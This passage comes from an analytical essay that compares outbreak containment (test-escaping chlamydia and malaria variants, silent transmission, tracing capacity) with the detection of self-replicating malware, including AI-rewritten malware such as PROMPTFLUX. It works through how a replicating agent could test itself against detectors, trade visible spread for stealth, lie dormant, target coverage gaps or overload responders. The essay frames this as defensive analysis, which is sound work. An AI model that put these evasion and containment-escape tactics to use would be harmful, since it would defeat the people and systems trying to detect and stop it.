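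In *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008) found that the variant made up 20% to 64% of chlamydia cases in eight counties whose tests missed it, and 7% to 19% in counties whose test detected it. They also compared the DNA of 48 specimens from Sweden, Norway, Ireland and France. All 48 were identical in five of the genes they examined, which points to a single lineage that had spread recently.

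The variant probably arose between 2000 and 2002, according to an estimate cited in *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test*, so it went unnoticed for roughly five years. Contact tracing for chlamydia is mandatory in Sweden, but it can do little about infected people who test negative.

The failure took so long to notice partly because it looked like a fall in infections. At laboratories using the two blind tests, the share of positive results fell from 7.8% in the first half of 2004 to 6.7% in the first half of 2006, while it hardly changed at other laboratories. Suspicion arose in Halland, a county on the west coast, when recorded cases dropped unexpectedly by 25%. *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* reports that researchers there ran samples through a second test with a different target, and 13% of the samples were positive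 only on that test. By one estimate, about 8,000 cases went undetected in 2006.

Switching tests restored detection. Reported cases rose from 32,555 in 2006 to 47,099 in 2007, which *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis* attributes to catching up on missed cases. In 2008 the makers of the two failed tests introduced versions that each test for two targets.

Herrmann and colleagues thought the variant's 64% share in the county of Dalarna might be too high for missed diagnoses alone to explain, and they left open the possibility that the variant also had some other advantage. It still reached up to 19% of cases in counties where tests could detect it, probably because people kept bringing it in from places where tests missed it.

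It happened again in 2019, when a Finnish variant of chlamydia escaped a different test. *Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis escaping detection* (Unemo, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) describes the first two cases found outside Finland. Both were in one Swedish county, where they made up 1.3% of positive cases over ten weeks. The variant had a characteristic one-letter change in its genetic code, and a related test with a different target detected it.

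### Malaria parasites without the target protein

Most rapid tests for falciparum malaria in Africa detect a protein called HRP2. Some parasites have lost the gene for it but still make people ill. *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* reports a survey of 12,572 people along Ethiopia's borders and estimates that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of falciparum cases because of the missing gene. One version of the deletion had recently become more common in every region sampled. The paper proposes that testing selected for the deletion because health workers treated the people who tested positive, so parasites without HRP2 stayed in the blood longer and infected more mosquitoes.

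Parasites lacking the gene were more common in neighbouring Eritrea. *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum* reports them in 21 of 26 patients at one hospital and 10 of 24 at another. These samples are small, but a test that misses anywhere near that share of patients is of little use.

It is harder to tell how long the parasites spread unnoticed than it was in Sweden. Researchers first identified the deletion in Peru in 2010. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* reports that samples examined more than a decade after collection show the deletion was already circulating in Ethiopia in 2009, before the tests were in wide use there. So the tests gave an advantage to a variant that already existed.

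Eritrea restored detection by abandoning HRP2 tests nationwide, the first African country to do so. Its clinics now test first for a different protein. *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes* found that two years after the switch, 9.4% of parasites sampled in three zones still lacked the HRP2 gene, and the old tests remained unsuitable. The World Health Organization recommends switching when 5% of cases escape the test because of the deletions, but by then the lineage is very unlikely to die out by chance.

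The malaria data also show that a second detection target can help less than its own detection rate suggests, because variants that escape one target may tend to escape the other. HRP2 tests also pick up a similar protein, HRP3, so a parasite is most likely to go undetected when it has lost both genes. In the Eritrean survey, 41.7% had lost the HRP3 gene and 9.4% the HRP2 gene. If the losses were independent, about 4% would have lost both, but 7.6% had.

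### Signatures for code that keeps changing

A content signature for malware is a byte sequence or pattern that occurs in every known copy of a program and seldom anywhere else. Scanners search files and network traffic for it, which works well as long as the copies stay the same. Polymorphic code changes its appearance with each copy, traditionally by encrypting the same program under a new key, and metamorphic code rewrites the program itself. A signature taken from one copy then fails on the next. Unlike the chlamydia variant, which changed once, such malware can change with every infection.

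Analysts who wrote signatures by hand could not keep up with fast worms, so researchers tried to automate the work. In *Polygraph* (2005), Newsome, Karp and Song observed that an attack on a particular weakness in a program must keep certain fragments unchanged to work. Each fragment may be too short to serve as a signature, since it also appears in harmless traffic, but several together are much rarer. Polygraph collected suspicious traffic, extracted the fragments that its samples shared, and combined them into signatures that missed few worms and raised few false alarms.

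An attacker can mislead a system that learns signatures from suspicious traffic by adding false examples to that traffic. With enough of them, the fragments they share may crowd out the real ones, leaving a signature that misses the worm or blocks legitimate traffic. Blocking legitimate traffic may do as much harm as missing the worm, because defenders who notice it will switch the signature off. Later systems tolerated more false examples, but the evidence that they work comes from constructed examples, because no highly polymorphic worm had spread on a large scale when researchers built them.

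In *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006) proposed signatures that describe the weakness being exploited instead of the attack. Such a signature matches any input that would exploit the weakness, however it is written, so the agent can't evade it by rewriting its code and has to exploit a different weakness. That is a serious obstacle for a worm with one method of attack, but a much smaller one for a worm that devises a new attack for each machine, like the University of Toronto prototype described in iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM*.

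### Malware that rewrites itself with a language model

Older polymorphic malware varies within limits its author built in, while a language model can write the same program in a new way every time. In June 2025 Google identified PROMPTFLUX, malware that uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes one version designed to do this every hour. PROMPTFLUX also tried to spread by copying itself to removable drives and shared network folders. But it was still an experiment. Its author had disabled a self-update function, and the program could not yet compromise a device.

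PROMPTFLUX also had fixed parts. It used Gemini to rewrite its code and avoid detection, so every rewritten version had to carry the same Gemini access key and the instructions for the next rewrite. Google's researchers found it by searching uploads to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, for code that contacted Gemini, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025).

Cisco's security researchers have since built a tool that looks for such traces, including stored prompts and the addresses of AI providers. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that the tool found CLOSEDQUORUM, a program that chooses its next step by a vote among four commercial AI models. The program therefore needs no command server that defenders could find and block, but it must contact AI companies. The copy Cisco examined had only placeholder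 access keys, so nobody has seen it work against a real target. Padding can also leave traces. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes LONGSTREAM, malware used against Ukrainian organisations, which contains large amounts of harmless decoy code, including 32 checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time.

Two experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether signatures can still detect a program after it has been rewritten. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write the same data-stealing program repeatedly, in some runs telling it to avoid its earlier solutions. The versions differed widely in structure and cost between $0.41 and $0.73 each, but a single signature matched all of them because the model never changed how the program's parts connected. In *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware*,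 Roedig, Murphy and colleagues (2026) used an AI coding tool to produce six successive rewrites of a test script, and each one evaded the rules that had caught the earlier versions.

The difference probably comes from whether the model had a specific detector to evade. Hortea and colleagues looked for a shared pattern after they had all the versions, and the model had varied its code without trying to evade any particular detector. The tool that Roedig and colleagues used could check each rewrite against the current rules.

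All the rewritten scripts behaved largely the same when they ran, and Roedig and colleagues found that monitoring this behaviour was much more robust than scanning the code. The main argument for behavioural detection is that a program that steals files has to open them and send them somewhere, however its code is written, and a replicator also has to copy itself.

It is less certain how well behavioural detection works in practice. In *Adaptive Detection of Polymorphic Malware*, Swami, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested 88 harmless polymorphic variants, not written by AI, against several defences. Commercial antivirus caught 34%, custom rules 74%, behavioural monitoring 76%, and all three together about 92%. If every miss were independent and produced a hidden case, Rc in the baseline example would be 2.2 with antivirus alone, 1.5 with behavioural monitoring alone, and 1.06 with all three.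 Even the combination would fall just short of control, and inherited misses would make the result worse.

Those figures are only a rough guide. The antivirus result may be unfairly low, since the variants did nothing harmful. The combined defences also raised false alarms on 3.5% of legitimate material. At that rate, a thousand ordinary programs would produce 35 false alarms, which is a lot to investigate while an outbreak is growing.

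Evidence from real machines looks better for defenders at first. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, though some only used an AI product's name as bait. Only 12 of the 405 had appeared on computers belonging to customers of Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company. The company's existing tools, including behavioural detection, had raised alerts for all 12.

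This is a security company reporting on its own products, with data that end in June 2025. A more basic problem is that Unit 42 searched for known malware by exact file fingerprints, so it would have missed a program that rewrites itself and gets a new fingerprint each time. The Swedish clinics had the same difficulty when they judged the spread of chlamydia by a test that couldn't detect the variant. Another vendor, Arctic Wolf, reported a worse result for signature scanning alone. Of the 22,331 files it analysed, signature-based antivirus had missed 39% at the time they were collected.

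### Selection has to wait, and foresight doesn't

In both the bacterium and the parasite, a variant that the test missed arose by chance, and treatment removed its competitors. Good containment slows this process because fewer infections mean fewer chances for such a variant to arise.

Suppose one new infection in 1,000 produces a variant the test can't detect. In the baseline example, 20 untraced introductions lead to about 140 further infections before they die out. There is about an 8% chance that one of those infections starts a lasting lineage that the test can't detect. If coverage falls from 80% to 70%, the chains of infection are roughly twice as long and the probability rises to about 15%. Tracing more people therefore helps both to end the outbreak and to end it before it can adapt.

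An agent that can test itself against the detector has no such delay. Before infecting anyone, it can look for a version that the detector misses. If it finds one, the first case already belongs to the invisible lineage, and a single introduction succeeds with probability 0.6, whatever the coverage.

A second signature is also much less of an obstacle to an agent that can test new versions of itself than to one that changes by chance. If chance changes evade each of two independent tests once in 1,000 infections, they evade both only once in a million. An agent that can try versions against both tests may need only some more attempts to evade the second.

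So far, people have done most of the planning for how malware will evade detection. PROMPTFLUX's author uploaded updated versions to VirusTotal, which Google's researchers thought was probably an attempt to test how well they evaded detection. Alerts from files in a test folder led Sophos, a security company, to a lab where an attacker was using AI tools to test malware against three commercial detectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools*. Attackers also copy evasion techniques from one another, far more readily than bacteria of different lineages share ways of evading a laboratory test. Help Net Security reports that text meant to confuse AI-based malware scanners appeared in unrelated programs within 12 months of its first confirmed use in an attack.

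Many attackers don't yet try to change the signs that give them away. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports Google's finding that the AI attack tools now in use "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Google expects these tools to become stealthier as the underlying models improve.

Testing against a detector is risky because the detector's owner may be watching, as PROMPTFLUX's author and the attacker in the Sophos case discovered. It also requires access to the detector. In Halland, the second test worked because the variant had been selected for evading a different one. Defenders facing an agent that plans ahead could try to recreate that situation by keeping one detector private and running it on a sample of the machines that the public ones have cleared.

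## What happens when it stays quiet while it spreads?

A detector only helps if somebody runs it, and people usually run one because something looks wrong. Silent spread, meaning transmission before a case shows any sign, gives them no reason to. As a result, each case infects more others before anyone isolates it, which can make an outbreak impossible to contain by tracing. The outbreak is also larger by the time anyone responds, but that alone mostly makes containment take longer and use more resources.

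### How much silent spread is too much

The standard measure comes from Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*. They define θ (theta) as the share of all transmission that comes from people who do not yet have symptoms or never develop any. Suppose health workers isolate people as soon as symptoms appear, and isolation prevents a share ε of the infections those people would still have caused. The reproduction number then falls from R0 to

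R0(1 − ε + εθ)

With perfect isolation, ε is 1 and only R0θ remains, the average number of people a case infects while showing no symptoms. Isolation alone therefore ends the outbreak if θ is below 1/R0. At an R0 of 2.5, the limit on θ is 40%. It drops to 33% if isolation is 90% effective, and to 20% if it is 75% effective.

Fraser and colleagues estimated both quantities for four infections:

| Infection | R0 | θ | Limit on θ for perfect isolation alone |
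|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 (Hong Kong) | below 11% | 25% to 50% |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0% to 20% | 10% to 25% |
| Pandemic influenza | at most 21 | 30% to 50% | 5% at the highest R0 |
| HIV | at most about 5 | above 80% | 20% at the highest R0 |

They concluded that effective isolation was enough to control SARS. For smallpox, even 90% effective isolation would not guarantee control, but adding effective contact tracing would. Influenza would be very difficult to control even with both. They thought tracing and a change in behaviour among people with AIDS would have done little to control HIV in the early years, although HIV spreads less readily than smallpox. They did not consider backward tracing, which could matter for an infection that stays silent for years.

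SARS was unusually easy to contain because people became most infectious five to ten days after falling ill, which gave health workers time to isolate them. With COVID-19, they had much less time. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* put θ at 62%, with a plausible range of 50% to 92%. At an R0 of 2.5, perfect isolation of everyone with symptoms would then leave a reproduction number of 1.55. In the simulations of *The implications of silent transmission for the control of COVID-19 outbreaks*, immediate isolation of every symptomatic case still left more than a quarter of the population infected. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, call silent transmission a key reason health services contained SARS but not COVID-19. They consider R0 and θ together a useful rule of thumb, and add many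 other factors, including how quickly one infection leads to the next.

Estimates of θ are uncertain because they depend on the incubation period and on what counts as a symptom. *Estimating the generation time for influenza transmission using household data* found that 3% of influenza transmission happened before symptoms if the incubation period averaged 0.61 days, and 76% if it averaged 4.3 days. In smallpox, fever comes before the rash, so θ is lower if health workers isolate people when the fever starts rather than when the rash appears.

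A higher estimate of θ doesn't always mean that control is harder, either. *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention* points out that observers early in an outbreak usually know how fast cases are growing and have to infer R0 from that. If cases double every five days and each infection leads to the next after exactly seven days, R0 is about 2.6. If more of the spread is early and the gap is only five days, the same growth implies an R0 of 2, and the limit on θ rises from 38% to 50%. But this only corrects an estimate of R0. An agent that moves its spread earlier while still infecting just as many others does become harder to control.

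In the baseline example, an untraced case passes on 0.7 of its usual infections and a traced case passes on 0.2. Silent spread can raise both shares. If nobody finds untraced cases in time, the untraced share rises to 1, and the tracing coverage needed to contain the outbreak rises from 60% to 75%. At the baseline coverage of 80%, Rc rises from 0.75 to 0.9, which is still below 1, so the outbreak still ends.

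Raising the share for traced cases does more damage:

| Share a traced case passes on | Coverage needed if untraced cases pass on 70% | Coverage needed if they pass on 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 75% | 86% |
| 35% | 86% | 92% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% |

A ten-point rise in the share of spread that happens before isolation hinders containment as much in traced cases as a thirty-point rise does in untraced ones. If the share for traced cases exceeds 40%, no amount of tracing is enough. How far silent spread raises that share depends on what tracers do when they reach a contact. If they wait for signs before isolating the contact, the share can't be lower than θ. If they quarantine every contact at once, the share depends only on how quickly they reach each one.

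This is why Fraser and colleagues found that tracing helps most when θ is intermediate. When θ is low, isolation alone is enough, and when it is very high, neither measure has much effect. In between, if isolation is more than 90% effective, tracing can reduce transmission by up to a further factor of four. They used simulations for the tracing results because their equations overestimated the benefit of tracing when isolation was imperfect. In the equations, isolating a person and tracing that person's contacts were independent, but tracers usually learn of contacts from the people they isolate.

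### A late start

Now suppose that each case is as easy to contain as before, and only the start date of containment changes. With no response, the number of current cases grows by an average factor of 2.5 per generation, as it did for a lineage the test can't detect.

If Rc is 0.75 once the response begins, the outbreak still ends however many cases there are by then, provided the tracers can keep up. Each case present at that point leads on average to about three more, or seven if it was untraced, so the total number of further cases grows in proportion to the number at the start. The response also has to last longer if it starts with more cases. Three generations at an Rc of 0.75 shrink an outbreak by a factor of about 2.4, so each extra generation of unnoticed growth takes roughly three generations of containment to undo.

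A late start matters much more if Rc is above 1, because the outbreak can then end only by luck. In the earlier example where the agent hides half its contacts, Rc is 1.25, and the chain started by one untraced case dies out with probability 0.78. The probability that all chains die out is 0.22 for six chains and about 1 in 25,000 for forty. Two more generations of quiet spread are enough to turn six chains into forty.

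In practice, an agent that stays quiet long enough can also push Rc up, because the late start leaves tracers with more cases than they can handle. If they normally reach 80% of contacts and have a third more cases than they can follow up, coverage falls to 60% and Rc is back at 1. New cases then add to the backlog, which lowers coverage and raises Rc further.

### Does isolation breed silent pathogens?

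A pathogen can't decide to stay quiet, but isolation might favour variants that do. Mellacher (2021), in *Endogenous viral mutations, evolutionary selection, and containment policy design*, shows why with a short formula. Let β be the number of infections a case causes per day at liberty, 1/μ the number of infectious days before symptoms would start, 1/γ the number after, and ν the share of cases that develop symptoms. Without isolation, R0 is β/μ + β/γ. If everyone with symptoms goes into isolation, it becomes

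β/μ + β(1 − ν)/γ

Suppose a virus has two infectious days before symptoms and five after, and 70% of cases develop symptoms and isolate when they do. A case then spends an average of 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.5 infectious days outside isolation. A variant with three days before symptoms and four after spends 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.2, an advantage of 20%. Without isolation, both would have seven days. Halving everyone's contacts favours neither, because it halves the spread of both. In this model, a longer infectious period before symptoms is an advantage only under measures that single out people with symptoms.

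*Modeling the evolution of SARS-CoV-2 under non-pharmaceutical interventions and testing* (Gurevich, Ram and Hadany, 2022) simulates two strains competing for the same population. In the main comparison, 35% of cases of the severe strain are never isolated, against 95% of cases of the mild one. Cases that are never isolated spread the virus for six days instead of three, but less intensely. If they are more than half as infectious per day as those that are isolated, the mild strain has the higher reproduction number. It can still lose when there are few restrictions, because the severe strain spreads faster per day and infects the susceptible people first. Strong or early restrictions slow the epidemic and can let the mild strain win. People are then less ill, but the virus is harder for tracers to find.

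Hiding can also make a pathogen less infectious. *Superinfection and the evolution of an initial asymptomatic stage* (Saad-Roy, Grenfell and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a pathogen has to multiply less inside its host to avoid causing symptoms, and so infects fewer people per day, though the infection may last longer. Even without isolation, evolution in such models can lead to a first stage with full symptoms, partial symptoms or none, depending on how steeply transmission falls as symptoms fade. So isolation may favor pathogens that cause fewer early symptoms, but the loss of transmission may keep them from evolving far in that direction.

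The evidence that any of this happened with COVID-19 is weak. Sunagawa, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Isolation may select for earlier and higher peak viral load*, analysed repeated measurements from 225 patients and found that the amount of virus peaked on average 5.5 days after infection with the earliest variants and 3.6 days after infection with Delta. In their simulations, isolating people when symptoms start favours an early peak, because more of the spread then happens before isolation.

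However, symptoms also came earlier. The incubation periods Sunagawa and colleagues cite fell from 6.65 days for the earliest variants to 4.41 for Delta and 3.42 for Omicron. On these figures, the virus peaked about a day before symptoms for both the earliest variants and Delta, so infections developed faster but did not clearly spread more silently. They acknowledge that other pressures could have produced the same pattern. Monkeys infected with the successive variants showed similar changes, which suggests that the differences come from the variants themselves but doesn't show what selected for them. Reports that Omicron caused more infections without symptoms fit the theory better, but by then many people had some immunity, which could also explain milder illness.

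*Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* (Blanquart, Hozé and colleagues, 2022) estimated from variant frequencies in England and elsewhere in Europe that the Covid variant Alpha had a reproduction number 54% higher than earlier strains, and that Delta's was 140% higher than Alpha's. It found no clear change in the average time from one infection to the next. On this evidence, Alpha and Delta displaced earlier strains because each case infected more people.

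Isolating people with symptoms can change both the silent share of transmission and its timing even if the virus doesn't evolve, and tracers might easily mistake either change for adaptation. Suppose 40% of transmission is silent and isolation then prevents half of the rest. The silent part is now 0.4 out of 0.7, or 57% of the infections that still occur. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* makes the same point about the pandemic, that the silent share rises whenever control of symptomatic cases improves. In simulations with the model *VIBES*, isolating everyone with symptoms also cut the average time between infections from 5.7 to 5.0 days.

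The models give good reason to expect isolation to favour silent variants, but there's no good evidence yet that isolation has produced one. That gap in the evidence hardly matters for an agent that plans ahead, since it can choose to be quiet before its first infection. How much spread it has to give up to stay quiet is more important.

### Trading spread for stealth

Eshghi, Sarkar and Venkatesh (2015), in *Visibility-Aware Optimal Contagion of Malware Epidemics*, worked out how an attacker can best balance infecting many machines against being noticed. Their attacker has two variants of the malware. The aggressive variant copies itself to every uninfected machine it meets, and defenders can see the traffic this causes. The passive variant does the same damage but never spreads, so defenders can't see it.

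Every machine is in one of four states:

- Susceptible machines have neither variant.
- Germinators are a small, fixed group under the attacker's direct control. When one meets a susceptible machine, it can install either variant or leave the machine alone.
- Zombies carry the aggressive variant, and any susceptible machine they infect becomes a zombie too.
- Passives carry the passive variant.

Let Z and P be the fractions of machines that are zombies and passives. The attacker tries to maximise the damage minus the cost of visibility, added up over a fixed period from 0 to T:

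J = ∫ [f(Z + P) − g(Z)] dt

The function f gives the damage from all infected machines, and each additional machine adds no more damage than the one before. The function g gives the penalty for being seen, which depends only on the number of zombies, and each additional zombie adds at least as much to that penalty as the one before.

At every moment the germinators could produce any mixture of the two variants. Eshghi and colleagues proved that the best policy never mixes them. Up to some time t* the germinators create only zombies, and after it they create only passives. (If being seen is costly enough, t* is zero and there are never any zombies.)

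A simplified example shows why. Suppose each infected machine is worth 1 per day to the attacker, a zombie's visibility subtracts 0.7 per day, and each zombie creates one new zombie per day on average. With s days left, a new passive is worth s, and a new zombie, counting all its descendants, is worth 0.3(e^s − 1). With three days left, the zombie is worth 5.7 and the passive 3. With one day left, the zombie is worth 0.5 and the passive 1. The two are equal with about two days left. Before then, zombies are better for the attacker because they have time to multiply enough to make up for their visibility. After that they don't, and passives are better. Mixing the two at either stage would lower the attacker's total.

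The example assumes that susceptible machines never run out and that damage and visibility grow in proportion to the number of infected machines. The full proof makes neither assumption. It works backward from time T, when a new infection of either kind is worth nothing, and shows that the values of the two kinds can cross only once.

The best policy still has a single switch in two variants of the model. In one, germinators can turn zombies into passives, so the attacker can spread aggressively for longer and silence the visible machines later. In the other, defenders restrict contact between machines as they see more zombies. In simulations the best policy typically did about 10% better than the best constant mixture. Errors of up to 40% in the defenders' estimate of the number of zombies changed the damage by only about 5%.

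Passives infect nobody, so their reproduction number is zero and they can't keep an outbreak going, however many there are. Defenders who find and isolate the zombies can bring Rc below 1 and stop the visible spread, but every passive stays in place and goes on doing damage. The outbreak can therefore be over in the epidemiological sense while most of the infected machines are still compromised. The drawback for the attacker is that the agent has to spread visibly first, which gives defenders their best evidence early.

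Eshghi and colleagues leave out several things that would make stealth less attractive. In their model, defenders have no patches, can't tell which machines are infected, and never discover a passive from the damage it does. The attacker also knows when the period will end. In reality, the period often ends when someone finds the malware, and how soon that happens depends on how visibly it has spread.

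Two real cases show how hard it is to choose between spreading quietly and spreading fast. Regin, a spying program, ran from at least 2008 until its discovery in 2014. Stuxnet, which attacked the control software of centrifuges, was first built to spread cautiously. Its designers worried that it was not spreading enough, so they released a second version that spread faster. That version went beyond its target area, and defenders found it.

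### Slow growth against patching

A worm can also stay quiet by spreading slowly all the time. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2010), in *Self-disciplinary worms and countermeasures*, studied worms that limit their speed to avoid detection and so infect more machines in the end. They cite the Atak worm as an early example. Detectors that look for unusual traffic volume or variation did not work well against such worms.

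Yu and colleagues treated the contest between the person spreading the worm and the defender as a game, and concluded that the defender needs to combine several countermeasures, such as detecting the worm and analysing the traces it leaves. This makes sense because slowing down helps a worm evade detection but not trace analysis. A slow worm stays under the alarm threshold, but it is active for longer and needs just as many connections to infect the same number of machines. Any network that keeps its records long enough therefore still holds the trail, and the random-walk method described earlier works on many slow worms. *On countermeasures of worm attacks over the Internet* considers worms that adjust their traffic to resemble normal background traffic. It proposes looking for them in the traffic's spectrum, the mixture of fast and slow fluctuations that make it up, and also exploits the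 attacker's conflicting aims.

Spreading slowly can make a worm die out if something other than tracing removes it from machines. Suppose owners routinely update or replace their machines, so an infection lasts 30 days on average. If each infected machine infects another every 12 days, the worm's reproduction number (R0) is 30/12 = 2.5. If it slows to one every 40 days, R0 falls to 0.75, and the worm dies out even if nobody notices it. A pathogen can spread more slowly and keep the same R0 if its infections last longer, but a worm can't do this when the patching schedule sets how long infections last.

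Even when the worm survives patching, spreading slowly doesn't necessarily let it infect more machines before discovery. Suppose each new infection has the same 1% chance of exposing the worm. It will then infect 100 machines on average before it is discovered, whether that takes a week or a year. Speed matters after discovery, while defenders prepare a response. If that takes seven days, a worm that doubles daily grows 128-fold, to about 12,800 machines, while one that doubles weekly reaches 200.

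The slow worm does better only if spreading slowly also makes each infection much harder to notice. In this example, the chance of noticing each infection would have to fall by a factor of more than 64, from 1% to below about 0.016%. That could happen against a detector with a fixed alarm threshold, since traffic just below the threshold may raise no alarm. It is much less likely when defenders can also find the worm through its code, behaviour or effects, because spreading slowly doesn't hide these.

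Slowness also gives tracers more time. *The importance of the generation interval in investigating dynamics and control* finds that contact tracing is relatively more effective against variants with a longer interval between one infection and the next. Tracing has to overtake the spread, so its success depends on how long the tracers' delay is compared with that interval. In the Shenzhen simulations, cutting the tracing time from 48 to 24 hours raised the highest R0 that tracing could contain from 1.70 to 2.39. If the virus did everything at half the speed, tracing within 48 hours would work about as well as tracing within 24 hours did in those simulations. Tracers can use the extra time only if they know about a case, and for most of the slow course of an HIV infection they have no sign of where to start.

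Once containment is working, however, a slow agent takes longer to eliminate. With an Rc of 0.75, 100 current cases shrink to about 6 in fifty days if a generation takes five days, but only to about 24 if it takes ten. Blanquart and colleagues found the same effect in competition between strains. Strains that transmit early have the advantage while an epidemic grows, but lose it to those that transmit later once the epidemic is shrinking.

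Pathogens with dormant phases may benefit slightly from spreading slowly, even when nobody is trying to contain them. *Quiescence wins* (Braun, Risse and colleagues, 2025) models two strains with the same reproduction number, one of which spends more time dormant. Neither strain has an advantage in a very large population, but in a smaller one, where chance matters, the slower strain is somewhat more likely to outlast the other.

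A response that stops when cases disappear is vulnerable to an agent that can wait. Hellewell and colleagues counted an outbreak as contained if there were no new infections from week 12 to week 16. That standard is reasonable for a virus that moves from one person to the next in about a week, but an agent that can lie dormant for a month could meet it and start spreading again in week 17.

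## What happens when it aims at gaps in the response?

An agent that lies dormant until defenders stop looking exploits a gap in time. An agent can also exploit gaps in place, which every response has because no health service covers all neighbourhoods, and no company guards all its machines, equally well. The formula for Rc uses a single figure for coverage. This causes little error when new cases arise at random, but the figure can be badly wrong when the agent chooses where they arise.

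### Coverage that differs from place to place

Suppose tracers cover 90% of hosts so well that a case there causes only 0.5 new cases, the figure for perfect tracing in the baseline example. Nobody covers the other 10%, where a case causes the full 2.5. If the replicator spreads at random, a tenth of new cases arise among uncovered hosts, and

Rc = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.7

so the outbreak ends. Now suppose the agent directs a share d of its spread to uncovered hosts, wherever it is spreading from. Then

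Rc = 0.5(1 − d) + 2.5d = 0.5 + 2d

This reaches 1 when d is 25% and 1.5 when d is 50%. The response is as good as before, and defenders who measure coverage as a share of hosts will still report 90%. They should instead measure the share of new infections that arise among covered hosts, which is 75% when d is 25%. That is difficult because nobody is looking for the other 25%. The outbreak looks under control because each case the defenders see causes only 0.5 more on average.

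Defenders gain less by making the gap smaller than by reducing how many new cases a case causes in the worst place. If they extend coverage to half of the uncovered hosts, Rc under random spread falls to 0.6. But an agent that can still find the remaining hosts needs to direct the same quarter of its spread to them to keep the outbreak going, and is worse off only because it will run out of uninfected ones sooner. If a case in the worst place caused 1.25 new cases instead of 2.5, the agent would have to direct two thirds of its spread there. If a case there caused fewer than 1, the agent could not keep the outbreak going by aiming its spread.

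Clustering can produce the same failure without any intent. People without a tracing app, for example, tend to know one another. Suppose a share s of uncovered hosts' contacts are with other uncovered hosts. Contacts run both ways, so if every host has the same number, (1 − s)/9 of covered hosts' contacts are with uncovered hosts. With random mixing, s is 10%. A next-generation matrix for the two groups, like the one used for hidden cases, shows that the outbreak can grow once s exceeds 5/14, or about 36%. Above 40%, the uncovered hosts can sustain it on their own.

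But clustering also makes the gap harder to enter. If s is 50%, Rc is about 1.3, but a case introduced among covered hosts leads to an average of 0.05 first infections among uncovered hosts. At least 19 of 20 such introductions therefore die out without reaching the gap. An agent that directs half its spread at uncovered hosts causes an average of 0.33 first infections among them, more than six times as many.

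An agent with intent can also choose where to start. If it directs half its spread at the gap and the number of new cases per case follows a geometric distribution, the probability that five introductions all die out is 0.56 when they occur among covered hosts and 0.09 when they occur among uncovered hosts.

### Gaps that open under load

Tracers have limited time, so an agent can also create a gap by causing more cases than they can follow. As with a late start, the baseline example loses control at about 1.33 times the tracers' capacity. To follow an outbreak near that threshold, suppose they can find at most 80 newly infected contacts per generation, which is 80% of 100. With N new cases in a generation, and N above 100, they still find 80 and miss the rest. Traced cases cause 0.5 infections each and untraced ones 1.75, so the next generation has

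0.5 × 80 + 1.75(N − 80) = 1.75N − 100

new cases. This equals N when N is about 133.

The balance at 133 new cases is unstable, because any distance from it grows by a factor of 1.75 per generation. An outbreak with 130 new cases shrinks to 59 after six generations, while one with 140 grows to 325. False alarms lower the threshold because they take up tracers' time. If half of that time goes to false leads, the tracers lose control at 67 cases.

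Real tracers can reduce this effect by hiring more staff or following the most dangerous contacts first. But an overloaded service gets slower, so contacts have infected more people by the time it reaches them, and the threshold comes earlier than 1.33.

Limited capacity makes many introductions at once worse than the same number in sequence. Without it, order wouldn't matter. A hundred untraced introductions would lead on average to 800 cases in total, and the qⁿ rule would give the same chance of extinction, because no chain would affect any other. With a limit, the chains compete for the same tracers:

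- If ten cases arrive per generation for ten generations, local infections peak at about 66 per generation and every chain eventually ends.
- If all hundred arrive together, they cause 175 infections in the next generation, then 206, 261 and 357.

Seventy-seven simultaneous introductions are enough to lose control. If introductions continue indefinitely, the tracers can cope with 14 per generation but not with 15. (These are averages, so luck will tip some outbreaks either way.)

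Introductions in sequence also give defenders time to learn. A signature they develop after the first introduction works against the tenth, but it comes too late if all ten arrived on the same day. The agent can learn from its failures too, so a sequence doesn't help only the defenders.

*In Reply* (Priesemann, 2021), a letter about infections acquired abroad, reports a similar tipping point, at which too many carriers go undetected and control fails. The finding comes from work on sudden influxes of cases and the workload of German health authorities.

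Britain seems to have passed such a point in March 2020, when it abandoned tracing in the community. LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds* reports the public inquiry's finding that the system could handle only relatively few cases and that the outbreak soon overwhelmed it. The inquiry also called the lack of widespread border controls a missed opportunity and said that two weeks of isolation for all arrivals could have had a significant impact. The arithmetic above supports this even if border controls let some cases through, because a measure that only delays introductions can keep the number per generation within the tracers' capacity.

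### The spreadsheet error in England

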